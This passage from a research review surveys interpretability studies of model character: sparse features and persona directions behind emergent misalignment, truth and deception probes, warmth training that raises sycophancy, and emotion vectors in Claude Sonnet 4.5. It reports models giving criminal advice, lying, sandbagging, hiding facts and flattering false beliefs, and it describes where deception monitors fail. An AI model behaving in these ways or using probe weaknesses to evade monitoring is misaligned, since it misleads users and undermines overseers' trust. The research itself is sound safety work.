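They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and numbered the features, also called latents, by rank. "Latent 10" is the feature with the tenth-largest average increase.

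A large increase in a feature's activation doesn't show that the feature causes anything, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they looked for the highest steering strength that kept incoherent responses to 10% or less. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, and latent 10 was the strongest.

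### The "toxic persona" and its sarcastic neighbors

Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, latent 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its direction promotes tokens related to killing and attacks, and steering with it makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. It also activates on jailbreaks that give the model a new persona. Its peak activation was higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

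Adding latent 10's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in the latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment appeared only at some point between 25% and 75% bad examples.

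Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning activates this feature. Steering the original model with latent 10 made it better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the model's existing representation of a villainous character, which also makes the model show that character's other habits.

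Subtracting the direction changes the activations at every token by a fixed amount, even where latent 10 is inactive, so it could suppress misalignment by shifting the model toward some other character. Setting latent 10 to zero wherever it is active would test more directly whether removing the feature suppresses misalignment.

Latent 10 doesn't control the whole change either. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satire in reported speech or sarcastic bad advice. Steering with latent 10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Steering with any single feature didn't reproduce the mix of bad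 behavior seen in any fine-tuned model.

### How quickly good examples reverse the change

Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and fine-tuned it again on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its responses were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four come to 140. All three counts are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

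Such a quick reversal suggests that the bad training mostly changed which character the model adopts and left the default one intact. But on a broader set of tests, some behaviors had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its latent 10 stayed above the original level.

### The same search in four open models

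Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o, but in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. They compared two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice in the same subject. This comparison cancels out the effects common to any fine-tuning, including the shared drift that Hunter and colleagues found across 24 trained-in traits.

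Harmful training amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It suppressed features for refusal, crisis support, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. However, most of the 200 features with the largest shifts in each direction had no clear connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure.

Vetter and colleagues chose 126 promising features by hand and used them to steer the well-behaved models. The table shows the highest misalignment rate steering produced while keeping incoherent responses to 10% or less, next to the highest rate fine-tuning produced in any subject.

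| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

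The 62.1% is an exception, since the average chosen feature in the other three models reached only 2.2% to 4.6%. Random features from the same top 200 reached 0.2% or less, so choosing features by meaning clearly helped, but the reported baseline doesn't include Gemma 3. Each rate comes from only 240 responses to eight questions.

How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model, so here too, features that were good indicators were not always useful for control.

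Steering also reduced misalignment, though unevenly. Subtracting the jailbreak-persona feature from Gemma 3 lowered the misalignment rate from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical version, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal one. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty worked even better in Gemma 2, where it lowered the medical rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. Since a lack of polite hedging is unlikely to be the source of the misalignment, there are probably many ways to push a model back toward its usual character, and the success of one is weak evidence of where the bad character was located.

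### Tracing the features to web documents

If these characters existed before fine-tuning, the model presumably learned them from its pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by average activation for each of 23 features that had induced misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and political blogs. Sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any subject.

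Fine-tuning on each feature's top 1,000 documents increased its activation in 21 of the 23 cases but did not make the models coherently misaligned, so making a villain feature more active is evidently not enough to make the Assistant behave like a villain. When the researchers selected documents for three of the features and lightly edited them into answers to questions, the most misaligned model gave misaligned responses 4.6% of the time, and 32% of its responses were incoherent.

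GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs from the same documents, and these worked better, with a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3. Pairs based on random documents reached 4.0% at the same learning rate. The villainous content therefore matters, but so does the answer format or the model-written phrasing. The documents came from a public collection because the models' training data is secret. Strong activation on a document also doesn't show that the model learned the feature from it.

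### Sparse features for the Big Five

Emergent misalignment is an extreme change. Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary traits, looking for one feature per Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The conscientiousness feature hardly changed when they reworded the test sentences, but the other four were less consistent. The table shows how many of 500 high-trait and 500 low-trait reactions activated each feature.

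| Trait | Layer | Original: high / low | Reworded: high / low | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9 | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 157 to 160 |
| Extraversion | 13 | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 319 to 298 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 274 to 151 |
| Openness | 6 | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 132 to 95 |

All the gaps stayed above the researchers' minimum of 80, so none of the features depends entirely on particular words. But the neuroticism feature's gap shrank by almost half, which suggests that vocabulary accounted for much of its apparent link to the trait.

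The agreeableness feature was inactive on 298 of the 500 agreeable reactions. If the model represents those reactions as agreeable too, it must do so through other features. The selection rule required only that steering with a feature clearly change the trait on at least one test question. The selected features can therefore influence a trait, but they may be only a small part of how the model represents it.

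### How much depends on the dictionary

An SAE can learn a different dictionary of features if its size or random starting values change. A small dictionary might have a single feature for sarcasm, while a large one might split it into sarcastic advice, sarcastic fiction and scathing reviews. OpenAI's results look like such a split, since several of the sarcasm features point in similar directions. The number of features found to control a trait therefore depends partly on the SAE's size and starting values.

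An earlier search by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had also found three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment. Both searches used the same SAE, so the overlap shows that different ways of selecting features can lead to the same ones, but not that another SAE would contain them. To test that, researchers could train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes, repeat the search in each, and check whether the best steering directions agree.

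The method also partly predetermines the conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies existing personas, because an SAE trained before the harmful fine-tuning can only represent the result using features it already has. Vetter and colleagues note that other tools might reveal features that form during fine-tuning.

### Very small adapters

Other researchers have studied emergent misalignment without a dictionary. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked in 2025 how small a change to the weights could produce it. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix W frozen and train a small addition to it. In the smallest version, rank 1, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b, and the layer computes

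Wx + (a · x) b

If W writes to the residual stream, the adapter can only add a multiple of the vector b to that stream. The dot product a · x determines how much of b it adds for each input x. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 parameters, compared with about 26 million in the matrix.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, one rank-1 adapter on one matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The change is small, but the bad character isn't stored in the adapter's 10,240 parameters, because the frozen weights still have to turn a push along the adapter's output direction, b, into lies, threats and criminal advice.

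Larger adapters don't necessarily cause more misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter, 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter, and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a large update can learn insecure coding as a separate skill, whereas a small one has to rely on an existing persona. But they did only one training run at each rank, and smaller Qwen models did not show the pattern. Training all the weights on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22%.

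### Does removing one direction work everywhere?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also computed a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned responses, as one would compute a persona vector. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made several differently trained versions more aligned. Directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. These results are the best evidence for a single, shared location in activation space, but Drake and Eberstadt point out that the tests used only one Qwen model and its fine-tuned versions.

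Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried more varied training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Format also mattered, since rewriting the medical advice as computer code in Qwen2.5-32B's training data produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original.

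They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, which helps explain why the second removal didn't lower the rate, but not why it raised it. Removing random directions would show whether almost any removal disrupts this model or whether the code direction normally suppresses some of its misbehavior. In either case, removing one direction doesn't correct every misaligned model.

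Even a model's own direction may account for only part of its misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed this direction from one model, misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from an already misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the misalignment rate fell by 36%.

Nadaf found those directions before any harmful training by running the original model on identical responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected who was speaking rather than what they said. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of responses. Removing them throughout the harmful fine-tuning lowered the final misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

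The persona directions therefore seem necessary for this model to become misaligned, but they account for only about a third of the misaligned behavior afterwards. They may not be specific to misalignment. The model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice when the directions were removed, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character.

Li and colleagues doubt that "persona" is the right word. Their fine-tuned models were more harmful on prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between harmfulness and distance from that data. Models prompted to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on one evil character on every prompt. But a persona direction could produce the same pattern if its strength depended on the input. A rank-1 adapter works this way, since it adds a fixed direction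 b scaled by a · x, which varies with the prompt.

The phenomenon is also less dependable than these experiments may suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that it appeared consistently across random seeds in only two of 12 open models.

### Attention heads behind the shift

A shared direction could still come from different components in each model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads that the models had in common. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three copies.

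They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those the original model produces for the same text.

| Training data | Misaligned responses | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and coherence did not fall when the top five were replaced. This is strong evidence that a few heads matter for a trained-in character, although it comes from nine prompts and one small model. The five heads don't account for the whole change, because copying them into the original model moved it only 22% to 52% as far in the misalignment direction as the full fine-tuning did.

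The experiment also doesn't show whether the heads store the bad character or only pass it on from earlier layers. Fine-tuning changed those layers too, so a head's output could differ from the original just because its input did. Restoring the heads' original weights, as in the test proposed for a sarcastic model, would help settle this.

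## Honesty and warmth as test cases

Developers usually want chat models to be honest, and many now want them to be warm too. Researchers have looked for both traits inside models, mostly as directions in the residual stream and occasionally in attention heads.

A model's "honesty" can mean that it represents whether a statement is true, that it intends to say what it believes, or that it admits when it doesn't know something. A model that repeats a myth from its training data is wrong but not lying. A model playing a con artist has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. A model that presents a lucky guess as knowledge says something true but hides its ignorance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing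 pressures it to lie.

### Directions for truth

Researchers first looked for internal representations of whether a statement is true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that could predict this from a model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction could separate true statements from false ones across different topics. Kenneth Li and colleagues added similar directions to selected attention heads while a model generated text, a method called inference-time intervention.

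A truth probe might detect only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a second classifier on the words alone. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, this classifier got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes, which use the activations of two Llama 2 models, got 96% and 99% right. The activations therefore carry information about truth that the wording alone doesn't provide.

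However, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the direction depends on the layer in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 1 on similar statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and country match, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false.

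By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement. Directions for the truth of arithmetic statements appeared later in the network, and probes transferred less well when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. Probes that judge a model's own answers have similar problems, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that even paraphrases and typos can affect them.

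### One general direction or several specific ones

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both general and specific truth directions exist. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

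One case was sycophantic lying, in which the model replaced its own answer to a science or math question with one from a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues then counted a true statement as the lie, because it went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would rank these statements backward and score near 0. A score near 0.55 suggests that the instruction to be dishonest changed the activations the probe read.

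A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the failures don't rule out a general truth direction, though training on one kind of truth may not find it. Ying and colleagues also extracted several perpendicular directions that each distinguished true from false across all the datasets, so there is more than one general truth direction.

To predict whether a probe would transfer, they compared probe directions using a modified cosine:

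cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each direction. Suppose two probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). They appear nearly opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the modified cosine is 91/109, or 0.83. The probes rank texts similarly because they give the same weight to the coordinate that varies most. The modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary one explained 56%. Low ordinary cosines between trait directions are therefore weak evidence that the directions measure different things.

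The general direction detected truth well but was not useful for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of a correct answer's probability to an incorrect answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this value by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general probe may combine several specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Both effects are small and changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

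Erasing information had a similar result. When Ying and colleagues removed the directions that predict one kind of truth, new probes could still detect the other kinds perfectly. This tests what a probe can recover from the activations, not whether erasure makes the model less honest.

### Why a truth direction does not locate honesty

An honest model and a skilled liar both need to represent the truth. Finding a direction in a model's activations that represents its beliefs is therefore not enough to locate honesty, which also depends on whether the model says what it believes.

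For example, let k be 1 if the model has learned an answer and −1 if it hasn't, and let r be 1 if it outputs a claim to know the answer and −1 if it outputs a denial.

| | Claims to know (r = 1) | Denies knowing (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (k = 1) | Honest | Lie |
| Doesn't know (k = −1) | Bluff | Honest |

Suppose the activation is just (k, r). The honest cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dishonest cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to (0, 0). The difference of means is therefore zero, and no single direction separates the two groups. The product k × r separates them because it is 1 for honest replies and −1 for dishonest ones. A linear probe could detect honesty from these activations only if the network computed something like this product and stored it along a further direction.

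Even that direction would show only whether a particular reply is honest. Honesty as a trait is the tendency to give honest replies across situations, which depends on whatever causes the model to produce them.

Genadi and colleagues found a similar gap when they steered Gemma 3 4B along the "truthful" directions from inference-time intervention. Its answers became more accurate both before and after a user challenged them, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as it did without steering. Across attention heads, the truthful and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of only −0.22, and the top 32 heads for each overlapped by 32%. In this model, giving a correct answer and keeping it when challenged seem to be partly separate.

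### Probes for deceptive intent

Some probes target the intention to deceive instead of the truth of a statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is trained to identify which prompt preceded the statement. It is not given the last five tokens, so its input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". It therefore has to rely on how the prompt changed the model's state.

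The original probe detected hidden insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests with an AUROC above 0.96, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. But the probe also flagged innocent fiction and role-play, so it may have detected something broader than deception.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which choices affect the probes' performance. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens together explained less than 6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

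No single pair of prompts worked well for every kind of lie. On ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose a different probe for each dataset from a set trained on particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. That figure is optimistic because they chose each probe by its score on the test data, and the best of many similar probes will score well partly by luck. On synthetic data, though, targeted probes often beat the standard one even when the researchers knew only the type of deception in advance.

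The largest gain came on questions where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. The standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. But such scores can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly detected lies about the other two. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

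### When a lie and an admission use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues found a way to hold the wording constant. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote. In one of its datasets, a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies, it denies knowing an answer that it knows. A detector that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset without using any activations.

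The researchers built a persona direction by subtracting the average activations of 13 honest roles from those of 12 deceptive ones. Across five datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.899 in Llama's middle layer, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe at the same layer. Directions built from random groups of roles scored below 0.814 in 97.5% of cases, so the choice of deceptive and honest roles mattered. But the same method averaged only 0.441 in Qwen2.5-72B, worse than guessing, and getting Qwen to play its roles more convincingly did not fix this.

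They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. None of the three main persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than the best random directions did, so their earlier results mostly reflected the wording of a denial. One direction, built from roles that hide their knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset but also 95% of the honest denials.

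The researchers also built a direction for whether the model can answer a question. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed each question with a denial, using the same two wordings throughout, and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing lies from honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording. The last column gives the threshold that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

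| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beats the threshold in two models, barely beats it in Qwen, and fails in Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. This partial success fits the example with k and r. When every reply is a denial, r is constant, so k is enough to tell a lie from an honest admission, but k alone is not enough when the replies vary.

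The knowledge direction may also respond to the kind of question instead of the model's knowledge. A classifier given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 95% accuracy. The lies and honest denials in the test also followed different questions, which is presumably why some random directions scored above 0.7. Al Zami and colleagues also tested the direction on models fine-tuned to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. It scored just above the random threshold in Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but fell below it in Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

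A useful monitor must also avoid false alarms. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies in any model.

The persona direction did affect behavior in a small test. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama 27 scenarios in which it had a reason to hide an unfavorable fact, and scored each answer from 0 (hid the fact) to 1 (revealed it). Adding the direction lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have made Llama play a secretive character instead of changing a general disposition to be honest.

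### Training models to be warm

Changing one trait can also change another. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

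The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages, so it presumably applies to particular models and conditions.

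The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to rule out other explanations:

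- **General ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad exam and on math problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the exam.
- **Safety training:** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length:** The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself:** Three models trained on cold versions of the same replies ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
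- **Prompting:** Asking a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

These controls make it likely that something about the warm style caused the extra errors. They don't show where in the network warmth and accuracy are connected, because the study measured only behavior.

### Shared internals or correlated training data

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and agreement may go together in the text models learn from. During post-training, human raters may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one, which would teach models to put harmony first.

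Both explain how a model might learn to connect warmth with agreement, and both are compatible with several internal arrangements. The two traits might share a direction, they might have separate directions that the same situations activate, or the fine-tuning might change weights that affect both. Correlated training data can produce shared internals, so the two explanations don't compete.

The rewritten replies might also have taught the models directly to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the full instructions given to GPT-4o, which was instructed to reassure users, validate their feelings and preserve every fact. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models could have learned to agree from those examples, even without an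 existing link between the traits. The cold control can't rule this out because its instructions removed reassurance and validation.

Researchers could train a model on replies that are warm but firmly correct the user, which Ibrahim and colleagues propose as a possible remedy. If that model stayed accurate, warmth and agreement would be separable in training. Researchers could also extract a sycophancy vector from the original model and subtract it from the warm model's activations, with a random vector as a control. If the error rate fell to the original model's level and the warm model still sounded warm, the two traits would also be separable in activation space.

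### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

More direct evidence of an internal link comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, who studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual-stream activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and computed

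v = mean(stories about this emotion) − mean(all emotions)

They then ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the main directions along which its activations vary, and removed those directions from each emotion vector. An emotion vector comes from stories about fictional characters, whereas a persona vector comes from the model's own replies in a given style.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers.

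The "loving" vector is the closest to warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages to which a suitable reply would express a different emotion, including one that calls the last response useless. In every case, the "loving" vector was more active at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, than at the end of the user's message. Across emotion vectors, activation at that colon correlated at 0.87 with activation during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activation at the end of the user's message. In an example from Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a user says that everything is terrible, and the "loving" vector is active before and during Claude's sympathetic response.

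To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. They then steered the model with an emotion vector on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time before steering, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences. The vectors influence these choices, though they may do so by making an activity's description seem more or less pleasant.

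When users made implausible claims, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people tend to remember coincidences and forget misses. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the typical activation length, it called the ability a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the idea more bluntly than it had without steering.

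One direction can therefore make this model both more affectionate and more willing to endorse a false belief. A general disturbance from steering probably doesn't explain this, because the "angry" and "desperate" vectors made the model harsher instead. The steering result is better evidence that the two traits share internals than the warmth-training results are, but it comes from a different model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning made the other five models less accurate by strengthening a similar direction.

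### A passing state or a lasting disposition

Emotion vectors track the emotion relevant at each point in the text. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own reactions afterward. They also aren't specific to the Assistant, since Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the same vectors when they replaced the human and the Assistant in a dialogue with two generic people.

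They also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid it or talked about something else. Depending on the type of dialogue, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognizable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a nonlinear form, or in the keys and values that attention can retrieve from earlier tokens.

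A warm disposition doesn't require such a state. Suppose two models have the same "loving" direction. In model A, its activation rises to 3 when a user is sad or rude. In model B, it rises to 3 when a user is sad but stays at 0 when a user is rude. The models look identical in a conversation with a sad user, but A is warm across more situations. The difference is in the weights that determine when the direction activates, so finding the direction doesn't locate the disposition.

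Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors came from pretraining, and that post-training changed when and how strongly they activate. Vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active, while more intense ones such as "enthusiastic" became less active. To find where warmth comes from, researchers would have to trace which attention heads, neurons and weights activate the "loving" vector in different situations.

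### Results on the four tests

All the candidates in the table are directions in activation space. None of the studies has traced them to a complete set of components.

| Property | Reading it | Producing it | Removing it | Leaving other abilities and traits intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Strong for simple facts, poor for sycophantic lies | Steering improves accuracy in one small model and has tiny effects in another | Erasing one kind of truth leaves other kinds readable, with the effect on behavior untested | Mixed: the general direction slightly worsens factual answers |
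| Intent to deceive | Good for some lies, below chance for others | Steering hides more facts in one model and 27 scenarios | Untested | Poor: probes flag fiction, and steering changes the model's manner |
| Admitting ignorance | Clear in two models, marginal in one and absent in one | Suggestive results only | Untested | Unclear: the direction may also track the type of question |
| Warmth | The "loving" vector becomes active before caring replies | Steering makes replies more affectionate | Subtracting the vector makes replies blunter, but this isn't ablation | Poor: sycophancy and harshness change too |

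## What location implies for editing character

Much of the interest in locating traits comes from the hope of editing them by changing the part of the network that carries them. Researchers have tested this approach more directly on facts than on personality, and their results did not support it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. After an edit, a model that had placed the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain might place it in Sweden. To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which estimates where the network carries a fact while it processes a prompt.

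Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then run the noised prompt again, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

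t = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring one group of layers raises the probability to 0.462, then t is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing finds the best place to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at those layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

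r = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should be more successful where tracing shows a stronger effect. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit, yet edits within those layers still worked.

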